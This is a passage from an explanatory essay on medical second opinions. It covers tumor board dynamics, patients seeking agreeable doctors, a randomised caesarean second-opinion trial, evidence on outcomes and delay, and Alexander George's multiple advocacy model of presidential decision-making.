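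Keating also took part in a later study with a more encouraging result. Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015), in *Tumor Board Participation Among Physicians*, surveyed 1,601 oncologists and surgeons and examined the care of 4,620 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Patients with advanced cancer lived longer if their doctors attended a board every week. But hospitals that run boards are probably better at treating cancer anyway, as The ASCO Post's *Impact of Tumor Boards on Cancer Care* points out.

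Studies comparing patients with and without a meeting have another problem, because the two groups may differ from the start. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, a 2021 review, includes a study of advanced colorectal cancer in which five-year survival was 44% with a meeting and 17% without. A few minutes of discussion could hardly cause so large a difference. Some patients die or become too ill before their cases can be discussed, and doctors may choose to present the patients they can still help. In another study in the review, women with the most advanced breast cancer lived a median of 13.6 months with a meeting and 19.4 months without, though this difference may have been due to chance.

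Newer evidence has the same weakness. *Same-Day Multidisciplinary Clinics for Patients With Newly Diagnosed Adult Solid Tumor Cancer*, a review from February 2026, reports 23% lower mortality with clinics where patients see several specialists in one day, but that figure comes from only two observational studies. A randomised trial would be far more convincing, but Kesson and colleagues thought team care was already too widespread to run one.

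### Who speaks, and what nobody mentions

Keating and colleagues suggested that boards may differ in how well they work, depending on their organisation and their members' expertise. *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* examined video recordings of 30 British meetings covering 822 cases. Surgeons spoke for 47% of the time and specialist nurses for 4%. The teams had 12 surgeons and 12 specialist nurses among their 44 core members, according to *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, so the imbalance wasn't due to there being more surgeons.

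In London, Gandamihardja and colleagues scored each profession's contribution from 1 to 5. Surgeons averaged 4.65 and nurses 1.79. On the same scale, information about the slides scored 4.42 and information about the patient's views on treatment scored 1.47.

Wihl, Rosell and colleagues (2021), in *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, counted what doctors and nurses at a Swedish hospital mentioned in 336 case discussions. Patients' other illnesses, which can rule out a treatment, came up in 48.5% of the discussions. Their preferences came up in 4.2%, less often than their occupations. In Hamburg, when doctors mentioned a patient's wishes, the board mostly ignored those wishes. One doctor, told that a patient might not want chemotherapy, replied that his colleague would "need to prevail".

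*Team functioning across different tumour types* reports that meetings at a Swiss cancer center gave little attention to patients' preferences and other illnesses, even though someone present usually knew the patient. Nurses may know the most about a patient's wishes, but they speak little in these meetings. *Exploring non-physician care professionals' roles in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* says one reason is that they often can't see the patient beforehand, and it also describes how doctors' dominance affects the discussion. It adds that nurses probably tell the doctor some of what they know before the meeting, so their short speaking time may understate their influence.

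A specialist's silence can affect the recommendation. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of ovarian cancer in which surgeons contributed less at centers with heavy caseloads, and fewer patients there had surgery. The surgeons' silence may not have caused the drop in surgery, since busy centers could differ in other ways. Tiredness may also affect the discussion, as interruptions and unfinished sentences roughly doubled in the second half of the recorded British meetings.

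Schweiger and colleagues recommend giving complex cases priority. This would save both attention and money, since discussing a case cost €212 in a Swedish study, mostly for doctors' time. Gandamihardja and colleagues suggest using a checklist, arranging seats in a U shape instead of rows, and appointing a chairperson, which the London team didn't have. They did not test whether these changes would improve recommendations.

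### How often doctors follow the board's advice

Doctors carry out most tumor board recommendations. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* (Hollunder, Herrlinger and colleagues, 2018) examined 3,815 recommendations from three boards in Bonn. Doctors followed about 80% of them fully or partly and departed completely from 8.3%. The records didn't show what had happened with the rest. In the studies that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed, doctors carried out 64% to 96% of recommendations.

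The most common reason for not following the board's advice in Bonn was that the patient refused the treatment, as happened in 115 of the 315 cases. Another 82 patients died before treatment began. In 76 cases the doctor decided against the treatment, and in about a quarter of these the board's recommendation had been unsuitable because the board lacked information about the patient. A board that asked about patients' wishes beforehand could have avoided some of the refusals.

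*Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* examined 290 case discussions from 2023 and found that doctors generally followed the board's advice on tests and treatment, but that only about a third of its recommendations to enroll a patient in a clinical trial led to enrollment. Patients' preferences were again a common reason for not following the advice. These rates measure how acceptable and practical the recommendations were, not whether they were correct.

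## Patients who seek reassurance or a preferred answer

Patients who arrange their own second opinions usually choose the second doctor, whereas a hospital chooses the members of its tumor board. If they dislike the second answer, they can try a third doctor. Patients will probably get better advice if they use this freedom to find a better doctor, but they may end up worse off than if they had stopped at the first if they use it to find one who agrees with them.

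### What patients hope to hear

Between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients have sought a second opinion, depending on the survey, according to Jahanzeb's review. Many gave more than one reason, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Reason | Share of surveyed patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmation or reassurance about the diagnosis or treatment | 49–81% |
| Advice from the "best doctor" or another expert | 46–70% |
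| More information | 24–75% |
| Unclear or unsatisfactory information from the first doctor | 15–31% |
| Dissatisfaction with the first doctor, or distrust | 10–24% |
| Access to a clinical trial | 3–10% |

Some of these figures come from very small groups. Olver, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Second opinions in medical oncology*, surveyed 355 Australian cancer patients, only 57 of whom had sought a second opinion. About 49% of those wanted reassurance, but the confidence interval runs from 21% to 77%.

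Patients who distrust their doctor seem to want something different from patients who are merely worried. Mellink, van Dulmen and colleagues (2003), in *Cancer patients seeking a second surgical opinion*, questioned 212 patients at a Dutch clinic. Of these, 62% wanted only reassurance or more certainty. The other 38% also had bad experiences or unmet needs, and they more often hoped for and expected a different opinion.

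Outside cancer care, patients can be more likely to hope for a different answer. Greenfield and colleagues cite a neurology clinic where 59% of patients seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% had come because their first doctor said no treatment was possible or the outlook was poor.

### Who gets a second opinion

Patients with more education, higher incomes or health insurance are generally more likely to get a second opinion. Olver and colleagues found that insurance doubled the odds, even though Australia provides free cancer care in public hospitals. A quarter of the patients who had not sought a second opinion said they didn't have enough money.

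Many people who would like a second opinion never get one. Jahanzeb cites a survey in which 79% of Japanese hospital patients said they would seek one for a cancer diagnosis, but among more than 2.6 million Japanese cancer patients, only 1.6% did. In a German survey, 94% of patients wanted a second opinion, but only 20% knew they could have one.

Distrust doesn't always lead patients to seek a second opinion. Some American studies found that Black patients distrusted clinicians more than white patients did but sought fewer second opinions. Some studies found no link between seeking a second opinion and race or education, and half of Mellink's patients had little education. Still, the patients in most of these studies are probably better off than those who never reach a second doctor, and their motives may differ.

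### Expecting a different answer and not getting it

Lehmann, Smets and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing uncertainty*, followed 70 Dutch cancer patients from before their second opinion until two months after it. Jahanzeb describes these patients as having advanced disease. Beforehand, 66% expected the second opinion to differ from the first. Afterwards, 56% found it largely consistent with the first and 33% completely consistent. So even if everyone who received a different opinion had expected one, more than half of the patients expected a different answer and did not get one.

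The patients' uncertainty still fell significantly. The change in their anxiety narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), so a larger study might have detected a modest improvement. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in uncertainty came from the second opinion. Some patients may have become more certain as their treatment went on.

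Some of the agreement may reflect the second doctor's reluctance to contradict a colleague. Patients may also feel more certain because of how the doctor presents the choice. van Someren, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Oncologists' Communication About Uncertain Information in Second Opinion Consultations*, analysed 12 recordings from the same project. Some oncologists seemed to downplay the uncertainty about a treatment they preferred and emphasize it when discussing the alternatives. One recommended a treatment by describing how well people tolerated it, without mentioning any drawbacks. The researchers chose the recordings for their variety, so the sample can't show how common these practices are.

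The second opinion also affected patients' trust in their first doctor. Hillen, Smets and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer patients' trust as a motivator to seek a second opinion*, found that reduced trust had motivated 21% of the patients in this project. Their trust recovered afterwards, except among patients whose second opinion differed from the first. The second oncologists tended to defend the first ones, but this had no apparent effect on trust.

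### Checking, seeking comfort and stopping at yes

Patients who ask for "confirmation" may want different things. Some want to know whether the first doctor was right, and would accept either answer. Others mainly want to feel surer about a plan they already expect to follow. A few may keep asking until a doctor gives the answer they want.

There is good evidence that many patients seek a second opinion to check the first. For *Seeking a second medical opinion*, Shmueli, Davidovitch and colleagues surveyed Israelis by telephone in 2011 and reached 344 who had obtained a second opinion in the previous year. Of these, 161 (47%) said they had wanted to test the diagnosis or had doubts about the treatment. The evidence that patients seek comfort is also strong, since reassurance is among the most common motives in nearly every survey of cancer patients. But many surveys put "confirmation" and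 "reassurance" in one category, so nobody can say how many patients would have welcomed bad news if it was correct.

It is harder to detect patients who keep seeking opinions until they get the answer they want. Patients can hope for a different opinion without doing this, and those who do it may not recognise or admit it. Olver and colleagues raise the possibility that patients shop for opinions "that align with their wishes", but didn't measure this. To do so, researchers would have to follow patients from doctor to doctor and record what each doctor advised and when the patient stopped.

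In a 1992 experiment described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they didn't. It was ordinary paper and never changed color. People for whom this was bad news stared at it much longer before accepting the result than people for whom it was good news. If patients treat medical opinions the same way, they will question unwelcome ones and accept welcome ones without checking.

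In Norway, workers need a doctor's certificate for most sick leave of more than three days and can choose their own family doctor. Most of these doctors earn a fee for each patient on their list. Markussen and Røed (2016), in *The Market for Paid Sick Leave*, used records on about 2.5 million workers to estimate how readily each doctor granted leave, allowing for differences between workers. If a doctor's reputation changed so that the average worker could expect one more day of leave a month, workers became about 14% more likely to choose that doctor over any given competitor. One day is a big difference, roughly the gap between the strictest and most lenient tenths of doctors.

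The doctors responded to this demand by becoming more lenient when they had room for more patients or faced more local competition. Markussen and Røed estimate that this raised sickness absence in Norway by about 4%. The workers were choosing a regular doctor rather than seeking a second opinion, and lenient doctors may also be more sympathetic. But the study shows that a doctor's judgment can shift toward what patients want when patients can leave.

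Vaccine exemptions in California look even more like shopping for an answer. After a measles outbreak in 2014, the state stopped letting parents refuse school vaccinations because of personal beliefs, but doctors could still exempt children on medical grounds. Medical exemptions among children entering kindergarten rose from 931 (0.2%) in 2015 to 4,812 (0.9%) in 2018, according to California Health & Human Services. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that parents shared the names of "vaccine-friendly" doctors by word of mouth and in closed Facebook groups. *Medical Immunization Exemptions from Doctors to Public Officials* (2020) cites an investigation that found five doctors had written more than half of 180 exemption forms in eight school districts.

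Some of the increase may have come from parents whose children had a genuine medical reason but who had previously used the belief exemption because it was easier to get. That doesn't easily explain why so many parents went to the same five doctors.

*School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* reports that medical exemptions in New York fell slightly after the state repealed its nonmedical exemptions in 2019. Such a repeal therefore doesn't always send parents looking for a compliant doctor. Finding one had been easy in California because its law didn't specify which conditions qualified and the state didn't review the exemptions. The California Department of Public Health must now review exemptions from any doctor who writes five or more in a year.

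### How asking until someone says yes defeats independence

Suppose a treatment is wrong for a patient, and each doctor has a 20% chance of approving it, independently of the others. If she asks up to five doctors and stops when one says yes, she has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting the wrong treatment, even though each doctor is right 80% of the time.

| Doctors she is willing to ask | Wrong treatment if one approval is enough | Wrong treatment if a majority must approve |
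|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

Suppose a patient asks five doctors, each with a 20% chance of wrongly giving her the answer she wants. If their mistakes are independent, asking all five can make her much safer if she counts every opinion, but much less safe if she needs only one approval, because each new doctor is another chance of a mistake in the direction she wants. If the doctors always made the same mistakes, her risk would stay at 20% no matter how many she asked.

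Shopping also makes the final approval less informative. Suppose half of the patients who ask for a treatment need it, and each doctor independently approves it for 80% of those who need it and 20% of those who don't. If a patient asks one doctor and is approved, the chance that she needs the treatment is 80%. If she was willing to ask up to five doctors and reports only the approval, the chance is about 60%. If she also reports that four doctors refused before the fifth approved, it is less than 2%.

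Probably few patients see five doctors about one problem, but seeing two is enough to raise the risk from 20% to 36%. A patient who dreads surgery may make the opposite mistake, going without an operation she needs because she kept asking until a doctor advised against it. She could avoid most of the problem by deciding beforehand how many doctors to consult and then weighing all their answers.

### When choosing an agreeable doctor is reasonable

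Reassurance has value even when the second oncologist agrees with the first. A patient facing months of chemotherapy may cope better if she is confident in the plan, and in the Dutch project a second opinion restored some patients' trust in their first doctor.

But a patient can get the same comfort from a doctor who is wrong. That comfort helps her decide well only if the second doctor would have told her about a problem. A second opinion is also an expensive way to get what the first doctor might have provided. Lehmann and colleagues found that most referring oncologists didn't realise their patients wanted more information. A longer first conversation might have met that need, although it wouldn't have caught a mistake.

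Patients can also have good reasons to look for a doctor who shares their priorities. Two doctors may agree that a treatment will probably add a few months of life and cause severe side effects, but disagree about whether it is worth having. The right answer depends on what the patient values. She may need to look for a doctor who takes her view seriously, since tumor boards often neglect patients' preferences.

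This defense covers choosing between outcomes, but not predicting them. A patient can reasonably choose a doctor who agrees that a few extra months aren't worth the side effects, but she gains nothing by finding one who tells her that the side effects are rare when they aren't. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a doctor who likes a treatment may also be too optimistic about it. To keep them apart, she could get the predictions from doctors she didn't choose for their views, then pick a doctor who shares her priorities to help her decide.

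The defense is also weaker when other people bear the consequences. Employers and taxpayers pay for Norwegian sick leave, and an unvaccinated child can infect classmates.

### Why satisfaction can't measure the quality of advice

In three Australian and German studies that Jahanzeb cites, between 79% and 94% of cancer patients called second opinions helpful and reassuring. In the Israeli survey, 84% were satisfied, and 91% preferred the second opinion to the first.

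The 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 177 of the 344 respondents answered that question, and 161 of them chose the second opinion. About the same number, 171, had said the two opinions differed, so the interviewers presumably asked mainly people who had heard conflicting advice. If two equally accurate doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, yet these patients chose the second doctor ten times as often as the first.

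The second doctors may have been better, since some patients had looked for a subspecialist. But many patients sought a second opinion because they already doubted the first doctor, and a third of all respondents chose the second doctor on the recommendation of a friend or relative. Patients who distrust one opinion and choose who gives the next will tend to prefer the second, whichever is right.

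Satisfaction also depends heavily on the doctor's behavior. *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* followed 164 German patients, most of them with breast cancer. The share satisfied with their doctors' communication rose from 62% to 92% after the second opinion. Better communication benefits patients, but a doctor who communicates well can still get the diagnosis wrong.

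Things unrelated to the advice can change patients' ratings too. In a Dutch study that Jahanzeb describes, patients whom the second hospital sent back to the first were less satisfied than those who transferred. Greenfield and colleagues cite a study in which neurology patients rated their second consultation higher than the first, but two years later their satisfaction had fallen to its level before the second opinion.

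Patients' beliefs about which doctors are better may not be reliable either. *Reasons, perceived outcomes and characteristics of second-opinion seekers* (Shmueli, Davidovitch and colleagues, 2019) reports that 63% of its Israeli respondents had gone to a private doctor for their second opinion, most often because they thought private doctors were more professional. Yet many Israeli specialists work in both the public and private systems, sometimes on the same day. Private patients were no more satisfied than public ones and no more likely to feel that their health had improved.

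Even patients' reports of feeling healthier are hard to interpret. The two Israeli papers draw on the same survey, but one reports that 77% felt an improvement after the second opinion and the other's figures imply about 47%, probably because the researchers counted different answers on the scale as improvement. Many of these patients would have improved anyway, and none of them could know how they would have fared if they had followed the first doctor's advice.

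## Whether patients do better after a second opinion

A patient can be pleased with a second opinion, and follow it, without being any healthier for it. When researchers report that second opinions help, they may mean any of four things:

- The doctors changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.
- Experts who reviewed the case thought the new plan was better than the old one.
- Patients lived longer, had fewer complications or felt better than similar patients who had no second opinion.
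- The improvement was worth the money and the delay.

Most studies show only that the plan changed. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment*, for example, compared first and second opinions for 470 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. More than 45% of the second opinions differed from the first, and almost 60% of the differences were major, such as starting with drugs instead of surgery.

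### A randomised trial in Latin American hospitals

The best evidence on measured outcomes comes from childbirth. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. The researchers hoped that requiring a second opinion would cut a hospital's caesarean rate by a quarter without harming mothers or babies.

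The researchers chose hospitals with more than 1,000 deliveries a year and a caesarean rate of at least 15%, according to London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*. They matched 36 hospitals in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the second opinion policy. In Brazil, they matched hospitals on location, number of deliveries and caesarean rate (Osis and Cecatti, 2006, *Brazilian doctors’ perspective on the second opinion strategy before a C-section*). Matching matters with so few hospitals because chance could otherwise put most of those with high caesarean rates in the same group. One Brazilian hospital closed for part of the study, so the researchers dropped it and its partner. The other 34 hospitals had 149,276 deliveries in the six months before the policy began and the six months after.

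Under the policy, a doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult an equally or more qualified doctor at the same hospital. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes the arrangement in its 2018 guideline on reducing unnecessary caesareans. The obstetrics department chose the consultants, who agreed to follow the trial's guidelines. These were mostly flowcharts covering the main reasons for a caesarean. The two doctors discussed the case, and the first doctor made the final decision.

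This advice was not very independent. The consultant knew what the first doctor had decided, had to keep working with him, and couldn't overrule him. But consulting a colleague in the same building presumably kept delays short, which matters when a woman is in labor.

The table shows how outcomes changed at hospitals with the policy, compared with the control hospitals. The figures come from WHO and from *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a review that found no other randomised trial of such a policy.

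| Outcome | Change per 1,000 births | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All caesareans | 19 fewer | 38 fewer to 1 fewer |
| Unplanned caesareans | 22 fewer | 43 fewer to 1 fewer |
| Planned caesareans | 2 more | 14 fewer to 18 more |
| Newborn deaths | 1 fewer | 4 fewer to 3 more |
| Stillbirths and early newborn deaths | 3 fewer | 10 fewer to 3 more |
| Newborns in intensive care for over a day | 7 fewer | 21 fewer to 8 more |
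| Mothers sent to intensive care or referred | no change | 4 fewer to 4 more |

The caesarean rate fell by 7.3% relative to the control hospitals (confidence interval 0.2% to 14.5%). Althabe and colleagues had hoped for a 25% reduction, which is well above the top of this range, and the bottom is close to zero. Porter and Bhattacharya (2004) called the reduction a "marginal benefit" in *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, a comment published with the trial. Women were about equally satisfied in both groups of hospitals.

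The trial found no harm to mothers or babies, which WHO rates as high-certainty evidence of little or no effect. That rating seems too high for deaths. The confidence interval includes three more newborn deaths per 1,000 births, which few people would accept in exchange for 19 fewer caesareans. The best estimate is slightly fewer deaths, and a policy that leaves the decision with the first doctor is unlikely to be dangerous, but the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm.

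It also counted all caesareans, not just the unnecessary ones. WHO warns that none of the studies behind its guideline reported how many caesareans were unnecessary, so some of the women who avoided the operation may have needed it.

### Why caesareans fell when the doctors nearly always agreed

Doctors obtained the required second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The consultants agreed with the doctors 96% of the time and changed the decision in 2% of cases. Before the policy, about 260 of every 1,000 deliveries at these hospitals were caesareans. Reversing 2% of those decisions would prevent about five caesareans per 1,000 deliveries, roughly a quarter of the estimated fall of 19 per 1,000.

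Chance could account for much of the difference, since the true fall may have been close to one per 1,000. Otherwise, doctors must have been deciding on fewer caesareans in the first place. They may have been more careful because they knew they would have to justify the operation to a colleague, the "sentinel effect" described by supporters of the American surgical programs. Or the flowcharts may have changed their minds. Every hospital in the Brazilian part of the trial received information on when a caesarean was appropriate, but only those with the new policy received the flowcharts, so the trial can't separate the flowcharts' effect from the consultation's.

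Osis and Cecatti surveyed 72 Brazilian doctors who had worked under the policy. Half thought it had been effective. Of these, 54% said the protocol was the most effective part and 29% said the consultant was. Doctors may misjudge what influences them, but a trial in Burkina Faso also suggests that guidelines can account for much of such a policy's effect. In *DECIDE*, hospitals trained doctors to use decision algorithms, audited their caesareans and sent them reminders by text message. The share of caesareans that were unnecessary fell from 19.0% to 6.6%, while at control hospitals it rose from 18.3% to 23.3%. These results can't be compared directly with the 7.3% fall in Latin America, because that trial measured all caesareans, not just unnecessary ones.

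The Latin American results may not apply to private hospitals, which in Brazil have higher caesarean rates. Of the doctors who had worked under the policy, 87% thought it was feasible in public hospitals but only 36% in private ones. The most common reason for doubting it would work in private hospitals was that doctors there would not accept a colleague questioning their decisions. Some also mentioned "other interests at stake". In the same survey, 87% of doctors cited convenient scheduling as a reason for Brazil's rising caesarean rate, and 33% cited money. Second opinions may therefore be hardest to introduce where doctors have the strongest incentives to operate.

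WHO found no research on whether the policy is cost-effective, and recommends it only for hospitals with enough senior doctors. Some of the Brazilian doctors pointed out that most public hospitals don't have two obstetricians on duty at once. WHO (2023) has kept the recommendation, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, lists guidelines combined with a required second opinion among the few measures shown to reduce caesareans without harm.

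### What experts expected for cancer patients

Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues' review at Memorial Sloan Kettering is the best attempt to judge whether changed treatment plans were better. The cancer center's own doctors assessed its second opinions for 120 patients, 30 each with colorectal cancer, head and neck cancer, lung cancer, and myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They expected 42 of the patients to benefit from a change in treatment. The share ranged from 23% of those with colorectal cancer or myeloma to 57% of those with head and neck cancer.

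| Expected effect or change in treatment | Patients |
|---|---|
| Any benefit | 42 |
| Better prognosis | 11 |
| Less surgery or none | 21 |
| Surgery added or extended | 6 |
| Observation instead of treatment | 9 |
| Harm | 2 |

Some patients are counted in more than one row. All 42 could expect less illness or fewer side effects, but only 11, seven of them with lung cancer, could also expect a better prognosis. The most common benefit was gentler treatment. Few of the first doctors had made glaring mistakes, since only five of their plans went against accepted guidelines in an unhelpful or potentially harmful way.

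The reviewers worked in 2020 and 2021 on the cases of patients who had come to the hospital in 2018, but they had instructions not to look at what happened to the patients later. Instead, they predicted how each plan would affect a typical patient in the same situation, so one patient's good or bad luck couldn't distort the verdict on a plan. But if the hospital's doctors are wrong about how much treatment a cancer needs, their colleagues will probably make the same mistake when they review the case.

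The researchers tried to limit this bias. They kept reviewers away from their own cases and paired a medical oncologist with a surgeon for every cancer except myeloma. They also replaced a four-level scale, which had included "minor" and "moderate" changes, with a yes-or-no judgment about whether the change would affect the patient's health. When the researchers tightened the definitions, the reviewers reassessed the earlier cases. These steps made it harder to count trivial changes as benefits, but they couldn't correct a belief that all the reviewers shared.

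A patient who has gentler treatment instead of an operation will avoid the operation's complications. Whether her cancer will come back is much less certain, and it may take years to find out. Later follow-up would be especially valuable for the nine patients who moved from treatment to observation.

### Patients who improved with or without treatment

In Burger and colleagues' study of the Dutch internal-medicine clinic, the main complaint improved or disappeared in 49 of 173 patients (28%). Nineteen percent of all patients improved after receiving a new treatment.

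| Main complaint afterwards | New treatment | No new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Improved or gone | 33 | 16 |
| Unchanged | 37 | 19 |
| Worse | 2 | 7 |
| Unknown | 25 | 34 |
| Total | 97 | 76 |

Patients with a new treatment seem to have done better, since 34% of them improved, compared with 21% of the others. But the doctors had recorded no outcome for 26% of the treated patients and 45% of the untreated ones. Among patients with a known outcome, 46% of the treated and 38% of the untreated improved. The difference was not statistically significant, even when the researchers included patients with no recorded outcome. Fewer of the treated patients got worse, though.

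Burger and colleagues conclude that at least 28% of patients "benefit from second opinions", although they acknowledge that they could not tell what had caused the improvement. The conclusion is too strong, because the study had no control group and so can't show that second opinions helped anyone. Of the patients who received neither a new diagnosis nor a new treatment, 22% still improved. Reassurance may have helped some of them, but others would have recovered anyway, especially if they had asked for a second opinion when their symptoms were at their worst.

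### Bypass patients whom a second doctor advised against surgery

The same problem arises with the 85 heart patients whom Thomas Graboys's group advised against a recommended bypass. Even if all 85 had done well, some might have done better with surgery. Researchers would need to compare them with similar patients who had the operation to know whether the advice was good.

Trials of bypass surgery provide part of the comparison in this case. They found that the operation lengthens the lives of patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart, but not the lives of patients with mild symptoms and only one or two narrowed arteries. A second doctor who advises the mildly ill patients against surgery therefore spares them an operation without shortening their lives, but the same advice could be fatal for a patient with a narrowed left main artery.

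The chairman of the Senate Special Committee on Aging opened the hearing at which Graboys testified by citing a federal study that found "no over-all benefit" from bypass surgery compared with less risky treatments. An average like this can't justify advising any particular patient against surgery, because it may combine patients who gain a lot with others who gain nothing. A second opinion is valuable if the doctor giving it can tell which patients would gain from surgery.

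### What second readings of breast biopsies might save

*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) estimates what would happen if American laboratories used second readings more widely. It combines the diagnoses of the 115 pathologists in the breast project with projected treatment and costs for the year after a biopsy. Without second opinions, 92.2% of biopsies would get the expert panel's diagnosis, compared with 75% in the deliberately difficult test the pathologists took.

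If every biopsy had a second reading, agreement with the panel would rise to 95.1%. But the cheapest policy was to get second readings only when the first pathologist found invasive cancer, DCIS or atypia. Care would then cost $5.907 billion in the first year, about 2% less than the $6.049 billion it would cost without second readings. Overtreatment would fall from 47 to 18 patients per 1,000.

The cheapest policy would do little or nothing for patients whose disease the first reader had missed. The figures imply that about 31 patients per 1,000 would get too little treatment without second opinions, and 26 if every biopsy were read twice. Under the cheapest policy, at most 951 diagnoses per 1,000 would be correct and 18 would lead to overtreatment, which leaves at least 31 patients with too little treatment.

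Looking at only one year also favors the cheapest policy, because overtreatment costs money right away, while a missed cancer may not cause symptoms or need expensive care until later. Over ten years, reading every biopsy twice might be better value. The analysis also relies on projected treatment, so it doesn't show whether real patients would be healthier.

### How much harm delay can do

A second opinion delays treatment for everyone who seeks one, but improves the plan for only some of them. The Memorial Sloan Kettering reviewers expected two of the 120 patients to be worse off. One needed a blood transfusion after her tumor bled during the delay, and the other received a chemotherapy regimen that the reviewers considered inferior. That rate of harm is low, but it may be an underestimate because the review included only patients who reached the hospital. It would have missed anyone who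 became too ill while waiting for an appointment.

Waits for a second opinion can be long. In the Dutch clinic, a quarter of patients had not seen their previous doctor for more than 248 days, though some of them may have taken months to decide they wanted another opinion. Such a delay probably does little damage to someone with long-standing fatigue, but it could be disastrous for someone with a fast-growing cancer.

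If waiting for a second opinion harms every patient slightly, the total harm can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Suppose each of the 11 Memorial Sloan Kettering patients with a better expected prognosis gained a year of life. The average gain across all 120 patients would be 1.1 months. If waiting shortened the average patient's life by more than that, the group would lose more life than it gained. For most cancers, a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to shorten life that much, and this rough calculation leaves out the benefits of gentler treatment.

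Patients can reduce the risk by asking the first doctor how long they can safely wait. Hospitals could also have a specialist review the scans and slides before the patient's appointment.

### The trial that would settle the question

To find out whether second opinions improve health, researchers could take patients who have just received a treatment recommendation, randomly offer half of them a second opinion, and follow everyone for several years. They would record survival, complications, costs and the time until treatment began. They should not rely mainly on how patients say they feel, because the reassurance of getting a second opinion could affect their answers.

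A trial testing whether second opinions improve survival would have to be very large. Suppose 70% of patients normally survive five years, and a second opinion raises that chance by 20 percentage points for 9% of them, about the share whose prognosis was expected to improve after a second opinion at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The overall five-year survival rate would rise by only 1.8 points, and the trial would need about 10,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this.

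The trial would need even more patients if some didn't keep to their groups. Some patients who weren't offered a second opinion would arrange one themselves, and researchers could hardly stop them, particularly in countries where patients have a legal right to one. Some who were offered one would decline. If this halved the difference between the groups, the trial would need about 40,000 patients in each.

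Randomising whole hospitals, as Althabe and colleagues did, would make it easier to measure the sentinel effect, which could spread to a surgeon's control patients if patients were randomised individually. With enough hospitals, researchers could also measure how much guidelines and second opinions each contribute, by giving some hospitals guidelines, some second opinions, some both and some neither.

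A trial could be much smaller if researchers got a blinded second opinion for every patient, then randomised only those for whom the two doctors recommended plans with different expected survival. If 70% of patients survived with the first doctor's plan and 90% with the second's, about 60 patients in each group would be enough. At the rate of disagreement assumed above, finding these patients would require second opinions for about 1,300 people.

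But patients and doctors would have to accept a random choice between the two plans, which they might do if both seemed reasonable. If the second doctor found that the first had misread a slide, no ethics committee would allow a random choice that could leave the patient being treated for the wrong disease. The trial would therefore leave out the clearest mistakes, where a second opinion probably helps most.

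## Alexander George's model of multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed multiple advocacy by studying past decisions by American presidents about commitments, interventions and escalations. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) identified where the advice had gone wrong in these cases and proposed a system for correcting such faults before the president chooses. In this system, advisers argue for rival policies, and an official called the custodian keeps the argument balanced.

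### Bargaining departments and a powerful White House staff

Foreign policy departments disagree partly because they do different jobs. Diplomats, generals and intelligence officers each know part of a problem, and each department has a budget and a mission to protect. If the president leaves them to settle their disagreements themselves, they bargain, and he may see only the resulting compromise.

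The political economist Charles Lindblom saw advantages in this, arguing that rival parties who keep adjusting to one another's moves can produce reasonable policy without a coordinator, even if they never communicate. But the strongest bargainer may not be the best informed, and an agency with friends in Congress can defeat one with better evidence. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* points out that Lindblom himself blamed "bargaining in the wrong place at the wrong time" for some of American government's worst features.

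President Nixon took the opposite approach. From 1969, Henry Kissinger's staff at the National Security Council (NSC) ordered studies from the departments and reviewed the options inside the White House. This could bring up choices that no department would sponsor, such as Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense had been willing to face the political consequences of recommending that the country give them up. I. M. Destler, who became a prominent critic of George's model, gave the NSC studies much of the credit for the decision.

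But a central staff can also narrow the president's choices. Robert Johnson, a former NSC staff member, was one of several observers who noticed "straw man" options in papers for the president. An author includes such options to make his favorite look sensible, so a paper that lists three options may offer only one real choice.

George called his model a "mixed system". It keeps the departments' disagreements, because each has good reason to look for weaknesses in the others' plans, but puts someone in charge of the debate.

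### What the president has to arrange

Under the model, the president must make sure that each option worth considering has an advocate, from outside the government if necessary. He must also even out the advocates' resources or compensate for the differences, and find and correct malfunctions in the process before they affect his choice.

*A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021) summarises three conditions under which George thought multiple advocacy would work best. No advocate should be far ahead of the others in power, competence, information, analytic resources or bargaining skill. The president has to take part to monitor and regulate the debate. There must also be enough time for argument and reply.

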